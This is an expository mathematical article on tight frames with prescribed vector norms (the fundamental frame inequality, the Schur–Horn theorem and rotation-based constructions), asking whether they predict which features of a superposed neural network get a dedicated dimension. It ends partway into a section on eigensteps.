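# Tight frames with unequal vector norms, and whether they predict which neural-network features get their own dimension

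## Features, frames and the question to be answered

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. The state of each layer is a list of numbers, its activation vector. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, mostly assumes that certain directions in the space of these vectors correspond to properties of the input, called features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites curve detectors in vision models and a gender direction in word embeddings as examples. If feature i has the vector w_i and takes the value x_i on some input, the activation vector h is the sum x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … + x_nw_n.

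In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing n features in fewer than n dimensions, so that some of the feature vectors are not orthogonal. It seems to be common, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that it is the norm in widely deployed networks. The paper points to Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, which uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), and to the image classifier ResNet-18, which uses 512 to distinguish 1,000 classes.

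When features overlap, anyone who reads off one also picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because most features are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p if the decoder always guesses 0 for the missing one. The two features can instead share the dimension, with opposite vectors +1 and −1. A decoder that sets negative values to 0 then recovers both perfectly unless they occur together and cancel, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05.

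### Dedicated, shared or ignored

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in small networks trained on synthetic data. A matrix W, whose columns are the vectors w_i, compresses n feature values into d numbers. The network then estimates the original values by multiplying these numbers by the transpose Wᵀ, adding a constant offset and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a sparsity S_i, the probability that it is zero in a given input, and an importance I_i, the weight the experimenter gives to squared errors in that feature.

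After training, a feature is in one of three conditions. The network may not represent it, leaving its vector w_i at or near zero. The feature may have a dedicated dimension, a direction that no other feature uses. Or it may share dimensions with other features, in which case w_i is clearly not zero but overlaps with their vectors.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a rule of thumb that frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together adds less to the loss. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) derived a similar ordering for a different small network, in which the most important features get a dimension each, a middle group shares dimensions, and the rest are not represented. But their "importance" is a coefficient in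 the function that the network has to imitate, whereas I_i is a weight on an error, so a threshold that holds for one need not hold for the other.

### Frames and the frame bound

Mathematicians had a theory of sets with more vectors than dimensions long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Duffin and Schaeffer introduced frames in 1952 for a problem in Fourier analysis, and signal processing took them up in the late 1980s. Casazza, Kutyniok and Philipp, in *Introduction to Finite Frame Theory*, give the standard definition. Vectors w_1, …, w_n form a frame if there are positive numbers A and B such that, for every vector u,

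A‖u‖² ≤ (u·w_1)² + … + (u·w_n)² ≤ B‖u‖².

In a finite-dimensional space, any set that spans the space is a frame. If A = B, the frame is tight, and A is its frame bound. The sum in the middle is then the same for every u of a given length, so the vectors cover all directions equally.

Two matrices contain most of the information about a frame. The frame operator F = WWᵀ is the d-by-d matrix equal to the sum of w_iw_iᵀ over all features. The sum in the definition equals uᵀFu, so a frame is tight exactly when F is A times the identity matrix. The Gram matrix WᵀW is n by n and lists the inner products w_i·w_j, with the squared norms a_i = ‖w_i‖² on its diagonal. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which applies both matrices to neural networks, points out that relabelling the features reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrix but doesn't change F. Rotating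 the whole space can change F but leaves the Gram matrix the same.

The Gram matrix WᵀW and the frame operator F = WWᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If WᵀWv = λv with λ not zero, multiplying both sides by W gives WWᵀ(Wv) = λ(Wv), so Wv is an eigenvector of F with the same λ. Swapping W and Wᵀ proves the converse. The Gram matrix of a tight frame therefore has the eigenvalue A exactly d times, and its other n − d eigenvalues are zero.

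The value of A follows from the lengths alone. Take the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each term w_iw_iᵀ has trace a_i, so the trace of F is a_1 + … + a_n. If the frame is tight, F is A times the identity and its trace is also dA. Hence

A = (a_1 + … + a_n) / d.

The lengths of the vectors in a tight frame determine its frame bound, which is the sum of their squared lengths divided by the number of dimensions.

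### How much of a dimension a feature uses

"Sharing" needs a measure, since a feature can overlap slightly with its neighbours or lie right on top of one. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = a_i² / [(w_i·w_1)² + … + (w_i·w_n)²].

The denominator includes the overlap of w_i with itself, which is a_i², so capacity can't exceed 1. It equals 1 exactly when w_i is orthogonal to every other vector, which means the feature has its own dimension. The expression is undefined for a zero vector, and Scherlis and colleagues set it to 0. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity in another form and called it "dimensionality". Shi and colleagues show that the two forms are equal, since multiplying the numerator and denominator of one by a_i gives the other.

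Capacity is a limited budget, because the capacities of all features add up to at most d. Ivanov and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the vectors span the space, so that F has an inverse. The denominator of C_i is w_iᵀFw_i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with F^(1/2)w_i and F^(−1/2)w_i as the two vectors, gives

a_i² ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i).

Dividing by the denominator leaves C_i ≤ w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i. The right-hand sides, added over all features, make up the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d.

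In a tight frame the formula collapses. There Fw_i = Aw_i, so the denominator is Aa_i, and

C_i = a_i / A.

In a tight frame, a feature's capacity, meaning its share of a dimension, is proportional to its squared norm, and the capacities add up to d. Scherlis and colleagues call this arrangement the "everything bagel". A feature has a dedicated dimension exactly when its squared norm equals A. Since capacity cannot exceed 1, no squared norm can exceed A. This requirement is the fundamental frame inequality.

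### Three vectors in the plane

The three unit vectors w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2) are at 120 degrees to one another. The squares of their horizontal coordinates add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, those of their vertical coordinates add up to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the cross terms cancel. So F is 3/2 times the identity and the frame is tight. The trace formula gives the same constant, since three squared norms of 1 divided by two dimensions is A = 3/2. Each vector has capacity 1/(3/2) = 2/3.

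*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this triangle to store amounts of red, green and blue in two numbers. This works for pure colours and for mixtures of two. It fails when all three are present, because the three vectors add up to zero and white is stored at the same point as black.

The next example keeps the unit lengths but changes the angles. Let w_1 = (1, 0) lie alone on the horizontal axis, and let w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (0, −1) form an opposite pair on the vertical axis. Elhage and colleagues consider this one of the natural ways to fit three features into two dimensions. F is now diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so the frame is not tight. The capacity of w_1 is 1/(1 + 0 + 0) = 1, while w_2 and w_3 each have capacity 1/(0 + 1 + 1) = 1/2.

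The rule C_i = a_i/A would wrongly have given 2/3 for all three, but it holds on each axis separately, with a bound of 1 on the horizontal axis and 2 on the vertical. A block is a group of features that share a subspace orthogonal to all other features, so each axis here holds one block. Ivanov and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on the remaining axis. The frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, so each hand sign has capacity 2/3 and each side of the coin has capacity 1/2.

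The two arrangements in the plane have the same three squared norms, and both use the full capacity of 2, but w_1 has its own dimension in only one of them. The norms alone therefore don't determine whether a feature gets its own dimension.

If the frame is known to be tight, the lengths can settle whether a vector gets its own dimension. When the two opposite vectors are shortened to length 1/√2, the squared norms are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Their total is 2, the frame bound is 1, and F is the identity. (Casazza and colleagues list nearly the same set, with the two short vectors pointing the same way, which gives the same F.) The long vector has a_1 = A and hence capacity 1, so in any tight frame in the plane with these lengths, that vector has a dimension to itself.

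### Can one know before training?

The inputs to a training run include each feature's importance and sparsity. The question is whether we can use this sort of reasoning to compute from them, before training the network, which features will get a dedicated dimension.

Tight frames may not predict which features get their own dimension. The experimenter sets the importances and the data fix the sparsities, but the lengths a_i come out of training, and frame theory takes them as given. Training also need not favour a tight frame. The sum of the squared overlaps w_i·w_j over all ordered pairs of different vectors is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the arrangement with the opposite pair of unit vectors. The triangle's sum is the lowest possible for unit vectors, by the bound n(n − d)/d that Shi and colleagues state, but a ReLU network doesn't minimise this sum. Elhage and colleagues note that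 a ReLU removes negative overlap entirely when only one feature is present. Since all the overlaps in both arrangements are negative or zero, both reconstruct such inputs perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were "far from a comprehensive theory" of the geometry of superposition when features differ. Four years later, Shi and colleagues still hold that geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements but do not predict which one training produces. There is still reason to try to predict it, because in the network of Scherlis and colleagues the loss depends on the vectors only through their squared norms and capacities, which are the quantities that frame theory handles.

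The features here are also independent of one another. When features are correlated, overlap can help, because one feature's presence is evidence for another's. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference. A theory that treats overlap only as harmful does not apply to that case.

An answer would be useful because a feature with a dedicated dimension is much easier to work with. Suppose someone reads feature i by taking the inner product of its vector with the activation vector. The result is

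w_i·h = a_ix_i + the sum of (w_i·w_j)x_j over all other features j.

Shi and colleagues call the two parts signal and cross-talk. For a dedicated feature the cross-talk is zero, so dividing by a_i gives x_i exactly, whatever else is in the input.

Overlap between features affects editing in the same way. Adding w_1 to the activation vector raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 in both arrangements of unit vectors. In the triangle it also lowers the readings of the other two features by 1/2 each, while in the arrangement where w_1 has its own axis the other readings don't change. Deleting feature 1 from the triangle by removing the direction of w_1 also removes a quarter of the squared norm of each of the other two vectors. Ivanov and colleagues connect this kind of overlap to the side effects of steering, the practice of pushing a language model's activations along a chosen direction to change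 its behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also contain traces of other properties that occur alongside the intended one.

An interpretability researcher could use a list of the features likely to have dedicated dimensions to decide where simple tools can be trusted. The list would not show whether the network uses those features, because capacity describes the geometry of W and, as Shi and colleagues stress, implies nothing about causal use.

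Getting from importances and sparsities to such a list, and finding out whether to believe it, takes five pieces of work:

1. Test whether a tight frame with a given list of squared norms exists.
2. If it does, build one, and find out how far the norms determine the angles.
3. If it doesn't, compute the arrangement with the least total squared overlap, and see which vectors get a direction to themselves and which share.
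4. Obtain the norms from importance and sparsity, which requires a definite training objective.
5. Compare the result with what training produces, including in the ReLU autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues.

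## Testing whether a tight frame exists with given norms

Number the features so that their squared norms run from largest to smallest, a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … ≥ a_n > 0. A tight frame with these squared norms exists in d dimensions exactly when

a_1 ≤ (a_1 + … + a_n) / d.

Johnson and Okoudjou (2008), in *Frame Potential and Finite Abelian Groups*, call this the fundamental frame inequality. Their version contains squares because they write a_i for the length of a vector. The right-hand side is A, the frame bound from the trace formula, which equals the sum of the squared norms divided by the number of dimensions. The test compares the largest squared norm with A, so it doesn't require the angles between the vectors.

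### Why one vector cannot be too long

Half of the claim has a very short proof. Suppose the frame is tight, and apply F to the longest vector. Since F is A times the identity, Fw_1 = Aw_1, and so w_1ᵀFw_1 = Aa_1. But F is also the sum of all the w_jw_jᵀ, so the same number equals

(w_1·w_1)² + (w_1·w_2)² + … + (w_1·w_n)².

The first term is a_1² and the others are at least zero, so a_1² ≤ Aa_1 and therefore a_1 ≤ A. Equality holds only if every other term is zero, which means w_1 is orthogonal to all the other vectors.

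In a tight frame, each feature's capacity is a_i/A, so this condition is the same as "no capacity exceeds 1". The norms alone determine what these capacities would be. If any of them exceeds 1, no tight frame with those norms exists.

Multiplying by d and subtracting a_1 from both sides gives another useful form:

(d − 1)a_1 ≤ a_2 + … + a_n.

The vector w_1 contributes a_1 to the coverage along its own direction and nothing along the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it. A tight frame covers all directions equally, so the other vectors must supply at least a_1 along each of those d − 1 directions.

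The inequality also limits the number of dimensions, since it is equivalent to d ≤ (a_1 + … + a_n)/a_1. This limit can be far below the number of vectors. Suppose 1,000 features have squared norms 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1000. These add up to about 7.49, so tight frames with these norms exist in at most seven dimensions. If the squared norms fall off more slowly, as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, …, 1/√1000, they add up to about 61.8 and the limit is 61 dimensions. With equal norms the limit is n, so a tight frame exists whenever there are at least as many vectors as dimensions.

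### The plane: closing a polygon

In two dimensions a geometric argument proves both halves of the claim. Let w_i have length √a_i and make an angle θ_i with the horizontal axis. The entries of w_iw_iᵀ are then a_i cos²θ_i, a_i sin²θ_i and, off the diagonal, a_i sinθ_i cosθ_i. The double-angle formulas turn these into

- a_i/2 + (a_i/2)cos 2θ_i and a_i/2 − (a_i/2)cos 2θ_i on the diagonal,
- (a_i/2)sin 2θ_i off the diagonal.

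Let X be the sum of a_i cos 2θ_i over all features, and let Y be the sum of a_i sin 2θ_i. The diagonal entries of F are (a_1 + … + a_n + X)/2 and (a_1 + … + a_n − X)/2, and both off-diagonal entries are Y/2. So F is a multiple of the identity exactly when X and Y are both zero.

The pair (X, Y) is the sum of one arrow per feature, each with length a_i and angle 2θ_i. Copenhaver, Kim and colleagues (2013) call these arrows diagram vectors in *Diagram Vectors and Tight Frame Scaling in Finite Dimensions*. The frame is tight when the arrows add up to zero, which means they form a closed polygon when laid head to tail. No side of a polygon can be longer than the other sides combined, so a_1 ≤ a_2 + … + a_n, which is the fundamental frame inequality for d = 2.

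For the converse, suppose that a_1 ≤ a_2 + … + a_n. We lay arrows 2 to n along one line in alternating directions, so their sum is a_2 − a_3 + a_4 − … . Since the lengths decrease, this sum is between 0 and a_2, so it is at most a_1. We then gradually turn the reversed arrows until all the arrows point the same way. The length of the sum changes continuously and ends at a_2 + … + a_n, which is at least a_1, so at some point it equals a_1. The first arrow, pointed opposite to the sum, then closes the polygon. Halving all the angles gives the vectors of a tight frame.

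Because the angles are doubled, opposite vectors produce arrows in the same direction, and perpendicular vectors produce arrows in opposite directions. The three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another produce arrows that form a closed equilateral triangle. The other arrangement from before, with one unit vector on the horizontal axis and an opposite pair on the vertical axis, produces one arrow to the right and two to the left, leaving a gap of length 1. In general, if the gap has length R, the eigenvalues of F are (a_1 + … + a_n + R)/2 and (a_1 + … + a_n − R)/2. With a total of 3 and a gap of 1, these are 2 and 1, which matches the direct calculation.

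Xu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Frames for Phase Retrieval from Edge Vectors of Optimal Polygons*, used the link between plane frames and polygons to study phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector from the absolute values of its inner products with a frame. They showed that finding the plane frames that make this recovery most stable is equivalent to a polygon problem from 1922, which asks for the longest perimeter at a given diameter.

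### Squared norms 3, 4 and 5

Suppose three features in the plane have squared norms 3, 4 and 5. These add up to 12, so A = 12/2 = 6. The largest squared norm, 5, is less than A, so a tight frame exists. The capacities are 3/6 = 1/2, 4/6 = 2/3 and 5/6, which add up to the full capacity of 2.

The polygon is the familiar right-angled triangle. Its arrows can be (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−3, −4), which point at 0, 90 and about 233.1 degrees. Halving these angles gives 0, 45 and about 116.6 degrees, and the vectors turn out to be

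w_1 = (√3, 0), w_2 = (√2, √2), w_3 = (−1, 2).

The vectors are numbered in the order 3, 4, 5, so w_3 is the longest. The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the squared vertical coordinates add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The cross terms are 0, 2 and −2, which sum to 0, so F is 6 times the identity.

The capacities also follow from their definition. The squared overlaps are 6 between w_1 and w_2, 3 between w_1 and w_3, and 2 between w_2 and w_3. The capacities are therefore 3²/(9 + 6 + 3) = 1/2 for the first feature, 4²/(16 + 6 + 2) = 2/3 for the second, and 5²/(25 + 3 + 2) = 5/6 for the third. Even the longest vector overlaps with both others, so no feature has its own dimension.

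### The boundary case

Squared norms 3, 1, 1 and 1 in the plane also add up to 6, so A = 3 and the largest squared norm is exactly A. The polygon collapses to a line segment, with the side of length 3 pointing one way and the three sides of length 1 pointing the opposite way. Halving the angles gives (√3, 0) for the first vector and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for each of the others. The first feature has capacity 1, and the other three share the perpendicular axis with capacity 1/3 each. This is the only tight frame with these norms, up to rotations and reflections of the plane and changes of sign.

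This no longer holds if the longest vector's norm changes slightly. If its squared norm falls from 3 to 2.9, A becomes 2.95 and the vector's capacity is about 0.983, so it overlaps slightly with at least one other vector. If its squared norm rises to 3.1, A is only 3.05 and no tight frame exists. After training, a vector's squared norm would equal A exactly only by coincidence, unless something in the training objective pushed it towards A. So if frame theory predicts dedicated dimensions for ordinary lists of norms, it must do so mostly for lists that fail the inequality, where the best arrangement is not tight.

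### More than two dimensions

The polygon argument only half survives in higher dimensions. Copenhaver and colleagues extend diagram vectors to d dimensions, where each vector w_i becomes an arrow of length a_i in a space of d(d − 1) dimensions. A set of vectors is again a tight frame exactly when its arrows add up to zero. The inner product of the arrows for w_i and w_j is

[d(w_i·w_j)² − a_ia_j] / (d − 1),

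which is never below −a_ia_j/(d − 1). Two arrows can therefore point in opposite directions in the plane, but in three dimensions the angle between them is at most 120 degrees.

This limit on the angles gives a second proof of the inequality. If the arrows add up to zero, the inner product of their sum with the first arrow is zero. The first arrow contributes a_1² to this inner product, and each of the others contributes at least −a_1a_j/(d − 1). So a_1² − a_1(a_2 + … + a_n)/(d − 1) ≤ 0, which rearranges to (d − 1)a_1 ≤ a_2 + … + a_n.

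The converse fails because most arrows in the larger space don't come from any vector, so a polygon that closes there need not correspond to a frame. For example, squared norms 3, 2 and 2 can be the sides of a triangle, but in three dimensions A is 7/3, which is less than 3, so no tight frame exists. Proving that a tight frame exists whenever the inequality holds takes a theorem about matrices.

### The Schur–Horn theorem

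One list of numbers majorizes another with the same sum if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. The list that majorizes is the more uneven one. For instance, (6, 6, 0) majorizes (5, 4, 3), because 6 is at least 5, 12 is at least 9, and both lists total 12.

The Schur–Horn theorem states that an n-by-n symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n and diagonal entries a_1, …, a_n exists if and only if the eigenvalues majorize the diagonal entries. If a 2-by-2 symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, its diagonal entries can be any two nonnegative numbers that sum to 2, such as (2, 0) or (1, 1), but they can't be (3, −1).

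To use the theorem for frames, one applies it to the Gram matrix WᵀW, whose eigenvalues for a tight frame are A (d times) and 0 (n − d times). The theorem then requires

a_1 + … + a_k ≤ kA for every k up to d,

and for larger k it requires that the sum of the first k squared norms not exceed dA. That is a long list of conditions, but all except the first are automatic. If a_1 ≤ A, then every a_i is at most A, and any k of them add up to at most kA. Beyond k = d the partial sums can't exceed dA either, because dA is the sum of all the squared norms. Only the condition for k = 1 can fail without another failing first, and it is the fundamental frame inequality.

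The introduction by Casazza and colleagues includes another set of conditions that looks stricter. For every j below d, a_j must be at most (a_{j+1} + … + a_n)/(d − j). These conditions also follow from the first one. If a_1 ≤ A, the first j squared norms use at most jA of the total dA. That leaves at least (d − j)A for the rest, so the right-hand side is at least A, which is at least a_j.

The other direction of the theorem shows that the inequality is also sufficient. Suppose a_1 ≤ A. Then there is a symmetric matrix G with the squared norms on its diagonal and with eigenvalues A (d times) and 0 (n − d times). Let u_1, …, u_d be orthonormal eigenvectors of G for the eigenvalue A, and let W be the d-by-n matrix with rows √A·u_1, …, √A·u_d. Then WᵀW = G, so the columns of W have the required squared norms. The rows of W are orthogonal and each has squared length A, so WWᵀ is A times the identity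 and the columns of W form a tight frame.

This test determines whether a frame exists. Computing one takes further work because the early proofs of the Schur–Horn theorem gave no way to construct the matrix, as Bownik and Jasper (2015) point out in *Existence of frames with prescribed norms and frame operator*.

### Vectors that share a subspace

If some of the vectors of a tight frame lie in a k-dimensional subspace, their squared norms add up to at most kA.

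This follows from projecting all n vectors onto the subspace. Casazza and colleagues show that the projections of a tight frame form a tight frame for the subspace, with the same bound A. By the trace formula, the squared norms of the projections add up to kA. The projection doesn't change vectors already in the subspace, and the others contribute zero or more to the sum. So the squared norms of the vectors in the subspace add up to at most kA. If they add up to exactly kA, the other vectors contribute nothing, so they are orthogonal to the subspace and the group is a block.

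Dividing the condition by A shows that features in a k-dimensional subspace have a total capacity of at most k. For k = 1, this means that the squared norms of features on the same line, such as an opposite pair, must add up to A or less. With squared norms 3, 4 and 5, A is 6 and even the two smallest add up to 7, so no two of these features can lie on the same line. With squared norms 3, 1, 1 and 1, those of the three short vectors add up to exactly A, which confirms that these vectors form a block and the first vector is alone on the other axis.

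The subspace condition adds nothing to the test for existence, because any k squared norms that are each at most A add up to at most kA. But it helps check a proposed arrangement, since it shows which groups of features can't share a line or a plane.

### Any frame operator

Trained weights need not form a tight frame, so it helps to have the test for an arbitrary frame operator too. Let λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the eigenvalues of F. Vectors with squared norms a_1 ≥ … ≥ a_n and this frame operator exist if and only if

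a_1 + … + a_k ≤ λ_1 + … + λ_k for every k up to d,

and the sum of all the squared norms equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. In other words, the eigenvalues, with n − d zeros added, must majorize the squared norms. The proof is the one above, with √λ_k in place of √A in row k of W and a final rotation to line up the eigenvectors.

*A generalized Schur-Horn theorem and optimal frame completions* (Fickus, Marks and Poteet, 2014) explains geometrically why these conditions are necessary, by adding the vectors one at a time. The first k vectors span at most k dimensions, so their frame operator has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to a_1 + … + a_k. Adding the remaining vectors can raise those eigenvalues but never lower them, so the k largest eigenvalues of the complete F must add up to at least a_1 + … + a_k.

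For a frame that is not tight, the later conditions can fail even when the first holds. Suppose F has eigenvalues 5, 2 and 2 in three dimensions and the squared norms are 4, 4 and 1. Both sets sum to 9, and the largest squared norm, 4, is less than the largest eigenvalue, 5, so the first condition holds. But the two largest squared norms sum to 8 and the two largest eigenvalues sum to only 7, so no such vectors exist.

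A list of norms that fails the test for a tight frame can still pass this more general one. Squared norms 3, 1 and 1 in the plane give A = 5/2, which is less than the largest squared norm, so no tight frame has these norms. But a frame with eigenvalues 3 and 2 does, with the long vector on one axis and both short ones on the other. One list of norms is also usually compatible with many frame operators. For three unit vectors in the plane, the larger eigenvalue can be anything from 3/2, where the frame is tight, to 3, where all three vectors lie on one line and don't span the plane. Knowing the norms of a trained network's vectors therefore narrows down their geometry, but it doesn't show whether they form a tight frame.

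### Who proved what

Schur proved that the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix always majorize its diagonal, and Horn proved the converse. The inequality that every finite tight frame must satisfy came from separate work by Peter Casazza, Matthew Fickus and three co-authors, who treated vectors somewhat like electric charges that repel one another. They announced the inequality in *Physical laws governing finite tight frames* (2003) and published the full theorem in 2006.

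Their argument uses the frame potential, the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of vectors. For fixed norms, some arrangement of the vectors minimizes this potential. In Johnson and Okoudjou's restatement of the theorem, every minimizing arrangement is a tight frame if the inequality holds, so a tight frame exists. The theorem also describes the minimum when the inequality fails, the case that matters most for dedicated dimensions.

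Antezana, Massey and colleagues (2005) made the connection with the Schur–Horn theorem explicit in *The Schur-Horn Theorem for Operators and Frames with Prescribed Norms and Frame Operator*, and extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces. They credit Casazza and Leon, and Kornelson and Larson, with earlier proofs for finite frames, and remark that those proofs can be adapted into simpler proofs of the Schur–Horn theorem. Fickus and colleagues trace the connection further back, to work on CDMA, a technique that lets many radio transmitters share one channel by giving them overlapping codes. Engineers working on CDMA had a problem much like superposition, with more users than dimensions.

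### Every list of capacities is possible

Every list of capacities C_1, …, C_n between 0 and 1 that adds up to d belongs to some tight frame. If the squared norms are a_i = C_i, the frame bound is A = d/d = 1. No squared norm exceeds 1, so a tight frame exists, and in it the capacity of feature i is a_i/A = C_i. (A feature with C_i = 0 gets the zero vector.)

For three features in the plane, the possibilities include all of these:

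| Capacities | Tight frame |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, with the third feature not represented |
| 1, 1/2, 1/2 | One vector on its own axis, and two shorter ones sharing the other axis |
| 5/6, 2/3, 1/2 | The vectors with squared norms 5, 4 and 3 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | Three equal vectors at 120 degrees to one another |

Mathematicians knew the same fact, independently of neural networks, as a result about projections. Dividing the Gram matrix of a tight frame by A gives a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0, which is an orthogonal projection onto a d-dimensional subspace. Its diagonal entries are a_i/A, the capacities. Kadison studied such projections in *The Pythagorean Theorem* (2002), and his work led to a complete description of their possible diagonals. In the finite case, any numbers between 0 and 1 can form the diagonal if their sum is a whole number,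 which is then the dimension of the subspace.

*Spectra of Frame Operators with Prescribed Frame Norms* (Bownik and Jasper, 2014) gives another form of the Schur–Horn condition, in which the diagonal must be a weighted average of reorderings of the eigenvalues. For capacities, each reordering is a list of d ones and n − d zeros, which gives d features a whole dimension each and the rest nothing. In the 3-4-5 example, the weights are 1/2 for the list that leaves out the first feature, 1/3 for the one that leaves out the second and 1/6 for the one that leaves out the third. The first feature is then included with total weight 1/2, the second with 2/3 and the third with 5/6, which are their capacities.

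The existence of a tight frame therefore can't explain why a network gives one feature its own dimension and makes two others share. A tight frame exists for every division of the d available dimensions in which no feature gets more than one. If a training objective depended only on capacities and favoured using all d dimensions, a tight frame could achieve the best division, whichever it was. But a tight frame's capacities also fix its norms up to a common factor, because a_i = AC_i. If the objective depends on the norms as well, the best norms may not be in these proportions, and then the best arrangement need not be tight.

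## Building the frame, and how far the norms fix its angles

Tight frames are easy to make when the lengths of the vectors don't matter. The n columns of any d rows of an n-by-n orthogonal matrix form a tight frame with A = 1, as Casazza and Woodland (2014) note in *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions*. Prescribing the lengths makes the problem harder, because the columns of the matrix must then have those lengths while its rows stay orthogonal and equal in length. The simplest method is to start with a tight frame whose vectors have the wrong lengths and correct the lengths one at a time while keeping the frame tight.

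### Rotating pairs of columns

Let the first d columns of W be √A times the standard basis vectors, and let the other n − d columns be zero. The rows are orthogonal and each has squared length A, so F is A times the identity. The columns have squared norms A (d times) and 0 (n − d times).

Now pick two columns u and v and replace them with

u′ = cosθ·u + sinθ·v and v′ = −sinθ·u + cosθ·v.

The cross terms cancel, so u′u′ᵀ + v′v′ᵀ equals uuᵀ + vvᵀ and F stays the same. The sum of the two squared norms also stays the same. As θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the squared norm of u′ moves continuously from that of u to that of v, so it takes every value in between.

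We produce the required squared norms from largest to smallest. At every stage, each unfinished column is full (squared norm A) or empty (squared norm 0), except that one may be partly filled, with squared norm p. If no column is partly filled, we use a full one and set p = A. Let a be the next required squared norm.

- If p = a, the column is finished.
- If p < a, rotate the partly filled column with a full one. This gives a finished column and a new partly filled one with squared norm p + A − a.
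- If p > a, rotate it with an empty column. This gives a finished column and one with squared norm p − a.

The column we need always exists. If p < a, the unfinished columns have squared norms that total at least a, so one of them must be full. If instead p > a and no column is empty, then every full column has A ≥ a by the fundamental frame inequality, so the squared norms of the unfinished columns add up to more than a times their number. But the squared norms still to be produced have the same total and are all at most a, which is a contradiction. The last column automatically has the right squared norm, so n − 1 rotations are enough. This also proves, without the Schur–Horn theorem, that the inequality is sufficient.

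The two columns are always perpendicular, since a full column is a basis vector that no earlier rotation has touched and an empty one is zero. This makes the angles easy to compute. If the other column has squared norm q, then sin²θ = (a − p)/(q − p). Scherlis and colleagues split one column's squared norm between two columns in the same way in their proof that every list of capacities is achievable.

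### Squared norms 5, 4 and 3

In the plane these norms give A = 6, so the starting columns are (√6, 0), (0, √6) and (0, 0).

To get a column with squared norm 5, we rotate the first column with the empty one. Up to sign, this gives (√5, 0) and a partly filled column (1, 0).

For the squared norm 4, rotate (1, 0) with the full column (0, √6). Here sin²θ = (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 3/5, and the results are

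(√(2/5), √(18/5)) and (−√(3/5), √(12/5)).

Their squared norms are 4 and 3, so two rotations complete the frame. The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6, the squared vertical ones add up to 18/5 + 12/5 = 6, and the cross terms are 0, 6/5 and −6/5, which sum to 0. The squared overlaps are 2, 3 and 6, the same as in the frame that came from the 3-4-5 triangle. The two frames differ only by a rotation or reflection of the plane and by the signs of the vectors.

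*Generation of Finite Tight Frames by Householder Transformations* (Feng, Wang and Wang) works through a larger case, with squared norms 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four dimensions, so A = 18/4 = 4.5. In the procedure above, the partly filled column has squared norm 0.5 after the first step, then 1, 1.5, 3 and finally 1, which is the last squared norm required.

### Reflections and other variants

Feng and colleagues replace rotations with Householder reflections, which are matrices of the form I − 2xxᵀ for a unit vector x. They choose an x with only two nonzero entries, so the reflection mixes two columns just as a rotation does, apart from the sign of one of them. The main advantage is speed, since the number of operations is proportional to dn, the number of entries in W.

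Dhillon, Heath and colleagues (2005), in *Generalized Finite Algorithms for Constructing Hermitian Matrices with Prescribed Diagonal and Spectrum*, use at most n − 1 plane rotations to replace the Gram matrix's diagonal with any list that the old diagonal majorizes, without changing the eigenvalues. They also give versions that produce the vectors directly. Tropp, Dhillon and Heath, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Constructing Optimal CDMA Signature Sequences*, develop a fast and numerically stable algorithm of this kind for radio codes. *Tight frame completions with prescribed norms* uses such rotations to add vectors to an existing set until the whole set is a tight frame.

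These methods are designed to produce a single frame, which is less than we need. Once we fix the order of the norms, the procedure above determines every angle up to sign, so it reaches only finitely many frames up to rotation. *Constructing All Self-adjoint Matrices with Prescribed Spectrum and Diagonal* (Fickus and Mixon, 2013) notes that most constructive proofs of the Schur–Horn theorem rely on plane rotations, and that nobody had shown that any of the earlier constructions reaches every solution.

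### Eigensteps

In *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths* (2011), Cahill, Fickus and colleagues give a method that does produce every solution. They choose the eigenvalues first and then the vectors.

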